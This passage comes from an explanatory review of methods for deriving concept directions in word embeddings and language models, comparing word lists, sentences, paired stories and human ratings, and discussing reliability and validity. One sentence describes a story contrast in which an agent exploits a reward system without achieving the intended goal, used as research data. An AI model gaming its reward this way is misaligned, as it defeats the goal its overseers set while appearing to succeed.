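| Other relations of meaning | 5 | actor, actress | 11–21 |

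They left out each pair in turn, averaged the offsets of the concept's other pairs, and projected the left-out pair's offset onto this average, using the causal inner product. For comparison, they also projected the differences between 100,000 random pairs of words. In 26 of the 27 concepts, the left-out pairs lay clearly further along the direction than the random ones. The exception was thing⇒part, with pairs such as (bus, seats).

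Passing this test doesn't show that the pairs meet the definition. The concept thing⇒colour passed with pairs such as (ant, black), but "black" is not "ant" with one factor changed. The offsets may agree only because each one goes from an object to a colour word. Random pairs don't share such a pattern, so comparing against them can't rule this explanation out. Parts of things have less in common with each other than colours do, which may explain the one failure.

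The French⇒Spanish direction also separated passages of French and Spanish Wikipedia, while male⇒female did not, as the theory predicts. For the intervention test, Park and colleagues found it difficult to write pairs of contexts that met their definition, so they computed h(W) from the word pairs instead. They added it to 15 contexts in which the model's next word was "king". After "Long live the", a small addition along male⇒female made "Queen" the most likely word, and a larger one pushed "king" out of the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely word became "woman" rather than "queen". Tests with other directions also matched the theory. For example, moving along French⇒Spanish had little effect on the choice between "king" and "queen".

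Almost all of these concepts concern grammar, spelling or language, and none resembles fairness or harm. Male⇒female is the closest to the social concepts that researchers use word lists for.

### Where clean pairs run out

Gender and language suit the definition because many pairs of words differ in almost nothing else. Such pairs are hard to find for fairness. "Fair" and "unfair" qualify, but they are equally good examples of adding "un-" to an adjective, which was another of the 27 concepts. "Judge" has no counterpart meaning an unfair judge. Fairness is mostly a property of actions and arrangements, which usually take a sentence to describe. "Medicine" and "poison" differ in harm, but also in purpose. Even the pair (bad, terrible), which is supposed to differ in how common the words are, also differs in intensity.

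To judge that two words differ in only one respect, a person must already understand the concept, either from their own knowledge or from a verbal definition. Defining the concept as a direction makes that understanding usable in a calculation.

Words with several senses cause a different problem. "Queen" is a monarch, a chess piece and a rock band, so its offset from "king" contains more than gender. Language models add to this problem because their vocabularies consist of tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so it has no single vector for the word, and Park and colleagues left such words out. They had no remedy for whole words that are also fragments of other words, such as the French "bas", which shares its vector with the first part of "basil" and "basin".

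Some concepts cannot vary independently. If an act is cruel only when it causes or aims at suffering, one of the four combinations of cruelty and suffering cannot occur, so the two concepts are not causally separable. The intervention theorem therefore does not guarantee that changing cruelty leaves suffering unchanged. Many moral concepts are linked in this way, so the theorem guarantees less about them than about gender and language.

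Park and colleagues also assume that each word has a definite value for the concept. "King" is male and "queen" is female, but "nurse" is neither, and studies of bias measure words like "nurse". In a language model, the projection of a context vector still has a clear interpretation in such cases. After "The nurse said that", it gives the odds of "she" against "he". The theorem does not provide a similar interpretation for the position of the word vector for "nurse" itself.

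### Words taken from sentences

The sentence around a word can show which sense is meant. *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes* (Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman, 2022) keeps the word list but takes each word's vector from sentences that contain it. The vectors come from BERT, which can predict a hidden word from the text on both sides of it. Each pole of an axis is a group of similar adjectives from WordNet, a database that records word senses and antonyms.

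A sentence such as "It was a ___ day" suits both "beautiful" and "ugly", so it does little to separate them. Lucy and colleagues therefore collected up to 1,000 Wikipedia sentences for each adjective, hid the adjective, and used BERT to estimate the probabilities of its synonyms and antonyms in that position. They discarded sentences in which the antonyms were more likely on average, and kept the 100 in which the synonyms were most likely. The axis is again the mean vector of one pole minus the mean vector of the other. They also tried standardising the vectors, so that every coordinate has the same average and spread across words.

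To check an axis, the researchers left out one adjective at a time and computed its cosine with the axis built from the others. An axis counts as consistent if, for each pole, the left-out adjectives fall on that pole's side on average. Three students then ranked the methods by how well the poles closest to an occupational group, such as writers or athletes, described it.

| Method | Average consistency | Consistent axes (of 723) | Average rank (1 = best of 5) |
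|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.101 | 503 | 3.49 |
| BERT, random sentences | 0.084 | 393 | 3.58 |
| BERT, random sentences, standardised | 0.111 | 468 | 2.64 |
| BERT, selected sentences | 0.101 | 436 | 3.33 |
| BERT, selected sentences, standardised | 0.133 | 512 | 1.97 |

BERT with random sentences produced far fewer consistent axes than GloVe. Standardising the vectors improved the results more than selecting the sentences did, and the best method combined the two. It produced only nine more consistent axes than GloVe, but its lead in the students' ranking was large. Some opposites remained hard to separate, including east and west for both GloVe and BERT, and lower-class and upper-class for BERT.

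Contextual axes can also score a single occurrence of a word, which GloVe cannot do. Lucy and colleagues replaced words for women in forum posts with "person" or "people", so that only the surrounding text could affect the score. These contexts lay closer to "detestable" in extremist men's forums than in ordinary relationship forums. Lucy and colleagues call such distances a "foggy window" into meaning. The score doesn't show whether the writers find women detestable or describe detestable things that happen to them. Health occupations likewise came out close to "unhealthy", presumably because doctors work with sick people.

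*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) applied contextual axes to whole texts. They had GPT-4 answer questions in a given role, such as a nonbinary person, and measured whether the answers exaggerated the role at the expense of the topic. They chose the pole words by statistically comparing texts GPT-4 wrote when given only the role with texts it wrote when given only the topic, instead of by hand.

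### Sentences and stories in place of words

A researcher can also find a direction without a word list by subtracting the mean vectors of two sets of texts. *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* (2023) compared this method with a single word pair on the chat version of LLaMA-2 7B, using the concept of how pleasant a situation is. The training data were several thousand pairs of sentences, such as one about forgetting to wear a mask when visiting a nursing home and one about forgetting it when visiting a pet store. The word pair was Love − Hate, inserted into the same prompt as the sentences.

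The direction Love − Hate could be used to pick the more pleasant of two new situations about 78% of the time, compared with 83% for the best method trained on sentences and about 60% for random directions. It could also be used to steer the model toward more positive or negative text. The methods differed much more when the experimenters removed each direction from the model's vectors and trained a new classifier on what was left. Removing Love − Hate made no difference to the classifier, but removing the mean offset of the sentence pairs made the concept much harder to recover. Love − Hate was therefore correlated with pleasantness but missed much of the information about it.

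This result depended on the method as well as the sentences. Logistic regression, trained on the same sentence pairs, had the highest classification accuracy but did no better than Love − Hate at removal. The mean has a mathematical advantage because removing the difference between two class means prevents any linear classifier from separating the classes on the data used to compute it. In the experiment, much of this effect carried over to new sentences.

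By 2026 researchers were using stories to derive emotion vectors. Anthropic derived vectors for 171 emotions in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the method on Google's Gemma 2 27B. Claude wrote 12 stories about each emotion on each of 100 topics, 205,200 in all, without naming the emotion. Hollowell then subtracted the overall mean of Gemma's internal vectors from each emotion's mean, as in the study of 23 emotions described earlier. To remove features unrelated to emotion, the method also finds the main components of variation among emotionally neutral dialogues and projects them out of every vector.

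The largest component of the resulting vectors ordered emotions from unpleasant to pleasant. Across 45 emotions, it correlated with human ratings at .72, compared with .81 in the original study. Much of this correlation was already present in the words of the stories. When Hollowell used the fixed token vectors, before the model had processed any context, the correlation was .48. For arousal, the scale from calm to excited, the correlation rose from .18 to .67 as the model processed the text, but this result depended on the layer and the set of emotions.

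The choice of stories can matter as much as the choice of words in a list. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) had two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write nine stories per emotion. They then computed directions in both models from each set of stories. The peak correlation with human ratings of pleasantness was between .72 and .83 for every combination of model and story set. For arousal, it was above .40 with Gemma's stories and at most .21 with Apertus's stories in both models.

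### Paired stories for 1,036 concepts

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, object to defining an emotion by contrast with all the others on a list. Most emotions on such a list are negative, so a vector for "calm" mainly points from negative to positive, and it changes whenever the list does. They instead contrast each concept with a named opposite and treat the pair as defining the direction, so "calm" against "anxious" is a different concept from "calm" against another opposite.

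Their method applies the idea of a counterfactual pair to whole stories. A person describes a contrast in one or two sentences, and a language model writes two stories with the same characters and setting, one for each side of the contrast. One contrast is between an agent that works toward the intended goal and one that exploits the reward system without achieving it. No pair of single words expresses this difference. Other contrasts are closer to ordinary moral vocabulary, such as compassion and cruelty or truthfulness and lying. The set covers 1,036 contrasts with about two million stories in five languages and ten genres, and cost roughly $500 to generate.

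A few stories are enough to classify others, but not to fix the direction. Scherbakov and colleagues measured both on three models:

| Stories per pole | AUC on new stories (median) | Cosine between two independently computed directions (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |

The two halves of the full set, with 500 stories per pole in each, gave directions with a cosine above 0.99. A high score on new examples is weak evidence that another sample would give the same direction, which is a concern when the sample is only twenty words.

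The directions also transferred to text not written for the purpose. Scherbakov and colleagues searched real chats and web pages for passages that scored highly on each direction, and a language model judged whether the marked words expressed the intended pole. It confirmed about half of the top candidates, including at least one for every contrast. Steering also worked for almost all contrasts. At the best settings, the average score for expressing the concept in fluent and relevant text was between 1.18 and 1.27 out of 2. These tests cover many of the moral concepts missing from the 2023 experiment on LLaMA-2.

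Paired stories still don't isolate a concept as completely as Park and colleagues' definition requires. The direction for warmth and coldness has a cosine of 0.943 with the one for empathy and indifference. With enough stories the two are distinguishable, but a text that scores highly on one will usually score highly on the other. The concepts themselves may overlap, since it is unclear whether a story could be both warm and indifferent.

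The stories also differ in vocabulary. "Sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none of those about hiding one. A scorer that only counts words and two-word phrases separated the two poles of a contrast with a median AUC of 0.986, almost as well as the directions did. High accuracy on stories is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents more than characteristic words. A better test is to replace the 60 most distinctive words with neutral ones such as "thing" and "place" and recompute the direction. For eight of the ten contrasts that Scherbakov and colleagues tried, the new direction had a cosine of at least 0.94 with the old one, but for a contrast about utilitarian reasoning the cosine was 0.78.

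Stories can express more than words because they can describe an action together with its circumstances. Using the same setting for contrasting stories also removes many of the differences that remain in a word pair. However, the concept then depends largely on the sentence that describes the contrast and on how the model that writes the stories interprets it. The contrasts that most need such a description are also among the hardest to learn. For egoism and altruism, and for truthfulness and lying, the two sets of stories use similar words, and their directions were among the slowest 5% to stabilise in all three models.

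## Agreement between directions and human ratings

The most common test of a direction compares items' projections onto it with people's average ratings of the same items, such as ratings of animals from small to large. The usual measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the projections rise with the ratings along a straight line, about 0 when there is no linear trend, and negative when the projections fall as the ratings rise.

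### Fifty-two comparisons with one method

Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) ran this test on 52 combinations of a category and a feature in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*. The nine categories were animals, clothing, professions, weather, sports, mythological creatures, world cities, US states and first names, most of them with 50 items. The 17 features included size, danger, gender, wealth and temperature. Some features don't suit some categories, such as temperature for first names, so the researchers chose combinations using their own judgement and a survey of which features people would use to describe each category. They then dropped four combinations, such as clothing by size, because the raters hardly agreed.

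Each pole of a word list had three words, such as {dangerous, deadly, threatening} and {safe, harmless, calm} for danger. The direction was the average of the nine offsets between words in opposite poles, which equals the difference of the pole means. The vectors came from a 300-dimensional GloVe embedding trained on about 42 billion words of web text. For each combination, 25 people placed every item on a slider from 0 to 100, with the pole words as labels at its two ends.

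The median correlation was 0.47, and 25 of the 52 correlations exceeded 0.5. Grand and colleagues also calculated the percentage of item pairs that had the same order in the projections as in the ratings. The median was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both measures were significantly better than chance in 32 of the 52 combinations.

These medians hide large differences, as a selection of the features shows:

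| Feature | Correlation with ratings, by category |
|---|---|
| Gender | names 0.94, professions 0.92, sports 0.85, mythological creatures 0.82, clothing 0.81, animals 0.70 |
| Danger | weather 0.79, mythological creatures 0.72, cities 0.71, animals 0.60, professions 0.45, sports 0.38 |
| Wealth | names 0.53, professions 0.53, states 0.52, sports 0.43, clothing 0.37 |
| Size | mythological creatures 0.70, animals 0.67, states 0.35, cities 0.14 |
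| Intelligence | names 0.65, sports 0.61, professions 0.47, cities 0.18, states 0.11, animals 0.08 |
| Indoors or outdoors | sports 0.65, clothing 0.32, professions −0.13 |
| Cost | states 0.02, clothing −0.09, cities −0.16 |

The gender and danger directions predicted human ratings in every category tested, and the cost direction predicted them in none. For animals, the correlation was 0.67 for size but only 0.07 for weight, which is puzzling because large animals are usually heavy. The vectors therefore contain an ordering that would probably have predicted the weight ratings fairly well, but the direction built from weight words did not capture it. One possible reason is that English words for weight, such as "heavy" and "light", also describe traffic, music and colours.

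A correlation of 0.67 still allows obvious errors. In *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, Erk and Apidianaki (2024) examined the order of 13 of these animals along the size direction. Mammoth and whale correctly ranked as the largest, but ant ranked third, ahead of dog and seal.

### How good the agreement could have been

If raters disagree, no direction can match their average perfectly. Grand and colleagues estimated this limit by splitting the raters into two halves and correlating the halves' average ratings. The median correlation between halves was 0.94, so the raters agreed well. Dividing each correlation between a direction and the human ratings by its limit raised the median from 0.47 to 0.52.

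The published figure of 0.52 is fairer than the 0.61 given in the study's preprint, *Semantic Projection*. In the preprint, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018) estimated the limit from how well one rater's scores correlated with the average of the others. The median correlation was 0.76. But the projections were tested against an average over 25 people, which is much less noisy than a single person's ratings.

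The adjustment raised the share of correctly ordered pairs even more, from 65% to 90% in the preprint and to 74% in the published version. Both adjusted figures look better than they are, because the same division would also raise the score for guessing from 50% to roughly 68% in the preprint and 57% in the published version.

Grand and colleagues also tested how much each part of the method contributed to the result. When they projected the items onto the mean of a single pole, the median correlation fell to 0.06. In the preprint, it was 0.18 for the pole with more of the feature, such as {large, big, huge}, and 0 for the opposite pole. Subtracting one pole from the other is therefore essential, at least for these features. Averaging several offsets also matters, because the nine offsets for a feature pointed in rather different directions. On average, each had a cosine of 0.533 with the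 mean of the other eight, an angle of about 58 degrees. They were still more similar to each other than to the offsets for other features, where the mean cosine was 0.095.

Most of the agreement came from the less extreme items, which are also harder for people to rate consistently, rather than from a few extreme items such as whales and mice. When the researchers removed the ten items with the most extreme ratings from each of the 32 successful combinations, the median correlation across the combinations fell by 0.14.

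The median correlation also varied by embedding: with the same word lists, it was 0.42 for BERT, 0.41 for FastText (a successor to word2vec), 0.33 for word2vec and 0.26 for ELMo. Larger models have not clearly produced higher correlations. In their 2025 study of language models, Kozlowski and colleagues projected the fixed token vectors of 301 words onto 28 directions and found correlations with human ratings from 0.3 to 0.7. The words and scales were different, so the comparison with GloVe is only rough.

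### Why some concepts agree better than others

Sociologists use the same test to check whether directions reflect social categories. In *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019) asked 398 people in the United States to rate 59 items, including foods, vehicles, sports, music genres and first names. Respondents rated, for example, how working class or upper class a steak is on a scale from 0 to 100. They also rated how feminine or masculine the items are, and how white or African American. The researchers computed the directions by averaging the offsets between antonyms in each of three embeddings.

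| Embedding | Class | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, trained on books from 2000 to 2012 | .53 | .76 | .27 |
| word2vec, trained on Google News | .58 | .88 | .75 |
| GloVe, trained on web pages | .57 | .90 | .44 |

The correlations for race depend heavily on the corpus. "Black" and "white" are also names of colours, and the researchers had converted the books to lower case, so they had five word pairs for race instead of seven. The three correlations for class are similar but moderate. One reason may be that the respondents rated class, while the direction came from pairs such as rich–poor, which concern money. People may also have had education or taste in mind when they called something upper class.

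Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans then repeated the test using ratings that psychologists had published in 1958, in which 30 college students rated 360 common words on 20 of Osgood's scales. Projections from an embedding trained on books from the 1950s correlated positively with the ratings on all 20 scales, and above .60 on six, including kind–cruel, good–bad and true–false. Agreement tended to be weaker on scales where the students had put most words near the middle, such as rounded–angular.

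Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs About People?*, found the same pattern for words that describe people, such as "judge", "thug", "nurse" and "toddler". Their 247 respondents rated 57 of these words on 17 dimensions. Some dimensions were general, such as good–bad, weak–strong, age and gender. For others, respondents estimated what percentage of such people belong to a certain ethnic group, or rated how strongly the word brings to mind an institution such as medicine or religion. Joseph and Morgan also used data from three earlier surveys and tried many combinations of embedding, word list and formula.

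The average correlation across all combinations and surveys was 0.32. The choice of dimension affected the correlation more than the choice of method. Even the formula with the best theoretical basis made little difference, and no embedding was best for everything. The word lists also mattered little, except for gender, where the words from the ends of the survey's own scale gave correlations about 0.5 lower than "he" and "she" did.

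The best predictor of agreement was how widely the words' average ratings varied on a dimension. Across the 17 dimensions, this variance correlated at 0.91 with the accuracy of the directions. Accuracy was high for gender and low for most ethnic categories, largely because the list contained many strongly gendered words, such as "mother" and "guy", and few that respondents linked to one ethnic group. Joseph and Morgan point out that a list of strongly racialised but ungendered words might well reverse the ranking. A correlation with ratings therefore depends on the items rated as well as on the direction. If all the items have nearly the same rating, even a good direction will have a low correlation, because small errors can change their order.

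The variance was also related to how people use a dimension. Joseph and Morgan asked another 402 people questions such as whether a mother is most likely to also be an adult, a sister, a son or a lady. The more strongly a dimension influenced these answers, the better the embeddings captured it (correlation 0.86). So embeddings seem to best capture the distinctions that people rely on when they label one another.

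Results for single words follow the same rule. The researchers checked whether the best method for each dimension placed each word above the words that respondents had rated clearly lower and below those they had rated clearly higher. The placement was right in 74.9% of cases on average, and almost always right for words with extreme ratings. On the dimension for how many members of a group are black, "thug" and "criminal" had perfect scores. "Liberal" did not, and the researchers could not explain why, since it was similar in the other respects they had considered.

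### One category or several

Grand and colleagues compared animals only with animals, whereas Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans put foods, vehicles and first names into one calculation. Testing within one category and testing across categories can give opposite results for the same direction. In this invented example, people have rated two items of clothing and two kinds of weather for danger, and we compare two directions with their ratings.

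| Item | Danger rating | Projection on direction A | Projection on direction B |
|---|---|---|---|
| scarf | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| boots | 20 | 1 | 6 |
| hail | 80 | 5 | 1 |
| hurricane | 90 | 4 | 2 |

Direction A has a correlation of 0.89 with the ratings over all four items, but it only separates weather from clothing and gets the order wrong within both categories. Direction B gets the order right within each category, yet its correlation over all four items is −0.93 because every item of clothing has a higher projection than any weather item.

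A test across categories is easier when the categories differ in the feature, because a direction that only separates them will score well. It is harder when the word vectors of one category are shifted along the direction for an unrelated reason. A test within one category removes both effects, but it also narrows the range of the ratings, which lowers the correlation. The results of the two tests are not interchangeable. A researcher needs a test across categories to compare the danger of storms with that of sports, and a test within the storm category to rank storms by danger.

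### Directions fitted to ratings

Instead of using ratings only as a test, researchers can use them to build the direction. Erk and Apidianaki did this with the ratings collected by Grand and colleagues. They looked for a vector **f** whose inner product with each word vector **w**ᵢ is as close as possible to a straight-line function of the word's rating yᵢ, by minimising

J = Σ (**w**ᵢ · **f** − c yᵢ − b)²

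where the constants c and b convert between the two scales. With few ratings, this fails for the same reason as a classifier trained on a short word list: a vector with 300 coordinates can usually match 50 ratings exactly, whatever they are. Erk and Apidianaki confirmed this by assigning the ratings to the wrong words, and the fit was still perfect every time.

They therefore combined the ratings with the word lists by treating the pole words as additional rated words with extreme ratings and by penalizing directions with a low cosine to the one from the word list. They fitted each direction to four fifths of the items in a category and tested it by placing the remaining fifth. With GloVe, the word list alone ordered 64% of pairs correctly, the ratings alone 54%, and the two together 80%. The gain averaged 27.3 percentage points in the fifth of category-property combinations where the word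 list had done worst, such as sports by speed, and 1.7 points in the fifth where it had done best.

This improvement is smaller than it looks, because the accuracy measure also counts mixed pairs of one new item and one item used for fitting. With 50 items in a category, these make up about nine tenths of all the pairs. A direction that reproduced the ratings it was fitted to and placed every new item exactly in the middle would get about three quarters of the mixed pairs right, even though it contained no information about the new items. A direction from a word list does not have this advantage. Directions fitted to the ratings alone did not benefit from it either, because they placed new items far outside the range of the scale.

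The combined method's mean squared error on new items was typically about 0.7, compared with about 1 for giving every item the average rating, so the ratings added a modest amount of information. Erk and Apidianaki had more than a thousand rated words for each of two other scales, word complexity and formality. On these scales, the word lists alone ordered 74% and 73% of pairs correctly with GloVe, and the combined method did slightly worse, at 72% and 69%.

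The correlation between a fitted direction and its ratings is much more trustworthy when there are more ratings and fewer adjustable numbers. For the pleasantness direction described earlier, Plisiecki used thousands of rated words and only 18 main components of the GloVe vectors. The correlation of .73 means the direction explains about 53% of the variance in the ratings, and correcting for the number of components barely changes this figure. Plisiecki also fitted directions for personality traits, each to 60 questionnaire statements. The correlation for conscientiousness was almost the same, at .72, but that direction used 20 components for only 60 statements, and the correction lowers the explained variance from 52% to 27%.

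A fitted direction can also be harder to interpret than a word list. In Plisiecki's study, the calm end of the calm-to-excited direction consisted of words for household objects, such as "shelf" and "drawer", and for the countryside, such as "cottage" and "meadow". People rate these words as calm, but the direction may partly measure whether a text is about furniture.

There is some evidence that a fitted direction captures degrees of a concept, not just two groups. *Beyond Labels* (2026) reports that human ratings of words on three dimensions change linearly with a word's distance from the boundary of a linear classifier. It reports the same relationship for beauty ratings of 21,979 landscape photographs in an image embedding. If this holds generally, examples labelled only "high" or "low" may be enough to learn a graded scale.

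### What the ratings themselves measure

A high correlation shows that a direction reproduces the raters' opinions, which may be wrong. In the study by Grand and colleagues, the correlation for intelligence was 0.65 for first names and 0.08 for animals, which do differ in intelligence. Names have no intelligence, so the raters could only report which names sound clever to them, and the embedding had learned similar associations from web text.

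The same applies to Joseph and Morgan's respondents, who estimated on average that 42.4% of thugs are black. A direction that matches this answer reproduces a stereotype, which is what a researcher wants for some purposes. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans set out to measure the associations that people in a culture share, and they argue against removing biased ones from an embedding. Erk and Apidianaki distinguish between cognitive science, which studies people's judgements, and social science, where ratings cannot serve as an absolute standard because the annotators are themselves biased.

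Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans also argue that their correlations are conservative, since bias and error in a survey can only weaken the agreement. This is true of random error, but a mistaken belief shared by the raters and the people who wrote the corpus raises the correlation.

Raters and word lists can share an ambiguity. The word "calm" appeared both in the safe pole of the danger list and in the label on the raters' slider. A carnival is harmless but not calm, so its human rating and its score on the direction may both have overstated its danger. Using the same words for the list and the slider ensures that the two measure the same thing, but a badly chosen word can then distort both in the same way.

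The directions also reflect how people associate concepts with each other. In the 2025 study by Kozlowski and colleagues, the cosines between the 28 directions tracked the correlations between the corresponding survey scales (r = 0.76). If people tend to rate the same items highly on two scales, the corresponding directions usually point a similar way. This is desirable in a model of how people associate concepts, but it also means that a word's position on one scale partly reflects its position on others.

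Testing whether a direction tracks facts or opinions requires a standard other than ratings. Caliskan and colleagues used the share of women in each occupation, and similar figures exist for the area of US states and the cost of living in cities. For danger, one could use accident statistics. Flying and driving would make a good pair of test items, since many people fear flying more even though it is safer.

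## How much the result depends on the words chosen

The correlation of 0.67 between a size direction and human ratings of animals comes from using one list of six words, {large, big, huge} and {small, little, tiny}. Another researcher might have chosen other words, trained the embedding on other text or used another formula. *Reliability* is how much the result stays the same under such changes, and *validity* is how well the direction measures the intended concept.

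A direction can be reliable without being valid. In the earlier example, the word list for having wheels contrasts cars, trucks and buses with foods and plants. Replacing buses with trams would probably give much the same direction, but that direction would still measure whether something is a vehicle, not whether it has wheels.

*Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (Du, Fang and Nguyen, 2021) applies three kinds of reliability from psychological testing to embeddings. Test-retest reliability is high if the bias scores stay the same after retraining with different random seeds. Inter-rater consistency is high if different scoring formulas, which serve as the raters, agree. Internal consistency is high if the individual words in a list give similar results.

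Internal consistency matters because researchers usually treat the words in a list as interchangeable signs of one concept. Deng and Li (2026) state this assumption in *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text Using the Word Embedding Projection*. They score posts from a Chinese fitness app for goal commitment, where one pole includes "persist" and "determination" and the other includes "quit" and "abandon". They hold that adding or removing a word changes the measurement's precision but not its meaning. If so, two lists for the same concept should agree apart from random error.

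### Six lists for "female"

Antoniak and Mimno tested published word lists on four collections of text: New York Times articles (7 million words), Wikipedia articles (99 million), Goodreads reviews of romance novels (25 million), and Goodreads reviews of history and biography books (14 million). These collections are small, but social scientists who study one genre or period often have nothing larger.

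They trained 20 word2vec embeddings on each collection, each on a different bootstrap sample. To make a bootstrap sample, they drew documents at random from the collection, with repeats allowed, until the sample had as many documents as the original. Some documents occur several times and others not at all, so a result that varies widely across the 20 embeddings depends on a few documents. Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, had already advised researchers to average over such samples, especially when the corpus is small.

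In Antoniak and Mimno's main example, a scholar wants to know whether reviewers portray women more negatively in one genre than in another. The measure is the cosine between a list of female words and the average of Caliskan and colleagues' unpleasant words. They computed it with six published lists of female words. Some consist mostly of general words and pronouns, such as "woman" and "she", and others of family words, such as "mother" and "sister". One begins with "lady", "nun" and "heroine", and another with "baker", "counselor" and "nanny".

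All six lists gave similar results for the romance reviews, but the results for history and biography varied widely. These two genres differed a lot with some lists and not significantly with others, so the scholar's conclusion would depend on which earlier paper the list came from. Antoniak and Mimno found similar variation in the large Google News embedding, so small corpora are not the only cause.

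Some of this variation is systematic, because the six lists partly reflect different ideas of what "female" should cover. The list with "baker" and "nanny", for example, contains occupations stereotypically associated with women, and a reviewer who dislikes a socialite does not necessarily dislike women. Adding more words to each list would make its result more precise without making the six results converge.

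### Shuffled pairs and similar poles

Antoniak and Mimno also re-paired the words, because principal component analysis works on the offset between the words in each pair. In the New York Times embeddings, the gender pairs of Bolukbasi and colleagues produced one dominant component. The words at one end included "herself", "ms", "her", "she" and "pregnant", and those at the other included "his", "himself", "baseball", "pitching" and "syndergaard", the surname of a New York baseball player. When they shuffled the pairs, no component dominated, and the words at the two ends no longer divided clearly by gender.

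For social class, shuffling pairs such as richest–poorest had the opposite effect and increased the share of variance explained by the first component. This may be because shuffling matches words of different grammatical form, such as "richest" with "poverty", and the difference in form can then dominate the offsets. A larger share of explained variance does not show that a direction represents class better. The share also depends on the number of pairs. With *n* pairs it cannot fall below 1/*n*, so even eight unrelated pairs reach at least 12.5%.

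The result also depends on how far apart the poles are. Antoniak and Mimno tested this with artificial lists, each made up of a random noun and its four nearest neighbours. The more similar two lists were, measured by the cosine between their means, the less variance the first component explained (r = −0.67). This is expected, because when two poles lie close together, the difference between them is small compared with the differences among individual words, so the offsets point in many directions. Among the published lists, the names of black and white Americans were more similar to each other than the lists of roles meant to capture the same contrast, and their first component explained less variance.

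A further score measures how far apart a direction places the two lists it was built from. It ranks the whole vocabulary by cosine with the direction and compares the average ranks of the two poles:

separation = | mean rank of pole A − mean rank of pole B |, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1

These are some of the scores for published lists in the Wikipedia embeddings, with the direction computed from the pole means:

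| Poles | Example words | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Career and family | executive, management; home, parents | 0.933 |
| Female and male | sister, mother; brother, father | 0.909 |
| Female and male | countrywoman, witches; countryman, wizards | 0.375 |
| Asian names and Chinese names | cho, wong; chung, liu | 0.110 |
| Black names and white names | harris, robinson; harris, nelson | 0.050 |

A low score can point to a problem with the word lists. The lists of black and white names came from census data and share surnames such as Harris and Robinson, so no formula could derive a useful direction from them. The second gender list contains unusual words, such as "sororal", that occur only a few times, which leaves little data for learning their vectors. Antoniak and Mimno cite Brunet and colleagues, who found that changes to the corpus affect bias scores more when the words are rare.

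A high score is much less informative. One artificial pair, {mile, miles, yards, yard, feet} and {example, instance, purposes, explanation, shorthand}, scored 1.000 after rounding, though the two lists are not obviously opposite ends of any concept. Part of the problem is that the same words are used to build the direction and to test it. If *d* is the difference of the pole means, the average projections of the two poles onto *d* differ by *d* · *d*. This is positive for any two groups of words with different means, so some separation is guaranteed.

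### The reproduction of 2022

Antoniak and Mimno published the 178 lists they had collected but not their code. van der Togt, Tiyavorabun and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rewrote the code from the paper's description, with help from Antoniak by email. They could not match the reported vocabulary sizes, though their figure for Wikipedia was closer to the official one. They reproduced most of the results. As in the original paper, the six female lists gave very different scores, shuffling removed the dominant gender component and sometimes strengthened the first component of other lists, and similar poles explained less variance.

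The details were less stable than the general pattern. In the New York Times embeddings, the original gender component had "herself", "ms", "her", "she" and "pregnant" at its female end. Only "she" and "pregnant" were among the reproduction's ten most extreme words, alongside "food", "water", "safety" and "smoking". The male end again included the baseball terms "pitcher" and "catcher" and the names of players. Most of the component's extreme words reflect topics in a few months of newspaper articles, although Van der Togt and colleagues write that it divides male from female terms nicely.

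Because the reproduction used the same corpora and lists, it confirms the calculations but leaves open how often other lists would behave this way. Antoniak and Mimno also had difficulty collecting the lists, because some were embedded in program code, one was incomplete, and for several papers they could not tell which list belonged to which experiment. They advise researchers to publish every list with the reasons for it and to repeat the measurement with an alternative list. Repeating the measurement also guards against choosing words to fit a result. They cite Ethayarajh and colleagues (2019), who showed that manipulating the lists can produce a desired score on the association test.

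### Leaving out one word at a time

Leave-one-out consistency avoids testing a direction on the words that built it. For a pole A with *n* words, the formula is

consistency of A = (1/n) Σ cos(aᵢ, d₋ᵢ)

where d₋ᵢ is the direction computed from all the words except aᵢ. Lucy and colleagues used this check for their adjective axes. They counted an axis as consistent if the average was positive for one pole and negative for the other.

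This rule uses zero as the boundary between the poles, so the component that almost all word vectors share can make an axis fail even if the axis orders every left-out word correctly. That may be one reason standardising the vectors gave Lucy and colleagues more consistent axes. Leaving out a whole pair and testing its offset avoids the problem, because subtracting one vector from the other cancels the shared component. Park and colleagues did this in their experiment on LLaMA-2.

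However, the left-out offset must not share a word with the others. Shared words inflate the average cosine of 0.533 that Grand and colleagues report between each offset and the mean of the other eight. Large − small and large − little, for example, both contain "large", so they are similar whatever the other words are. Even if the six words had nothing in common, with vectors of equal length at right angles to each other, the same calculation would give 2/√22, or about 0.43, so most of the reported agreement could come from the shared words.

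### PairDir and the soft–hard list

Andrei Boutyline and Ethan Johnston proposed a measure called PairDir in *Forging Better Axes* (2023). It measures how parallel the offsets oᵢ = aᵢ − bᵢ are, by averaging the cosine over every two different pairs in the list:

PairDir = (1 / n(n − 1)) Σ cos(oᵢ, oⱼ), for all i ≠ j

A score of 1 means that all the offsets point the same way, and a score near 0 means that on average they share no common direction. Each pair also gets its own score, the average cosine between its offset and the others. *test_anchors*, the manual page for a text2map function that computes PairDir, quotes Boutyline and Johnston's finding that PairDir explained axis accuracy better than other reliability measures did.

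text2map's documentation works through one of their examples in the Google News embedding. The list comes from Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans and is meant to measure softness against hardness.

| Pair | Score |
|---|---|
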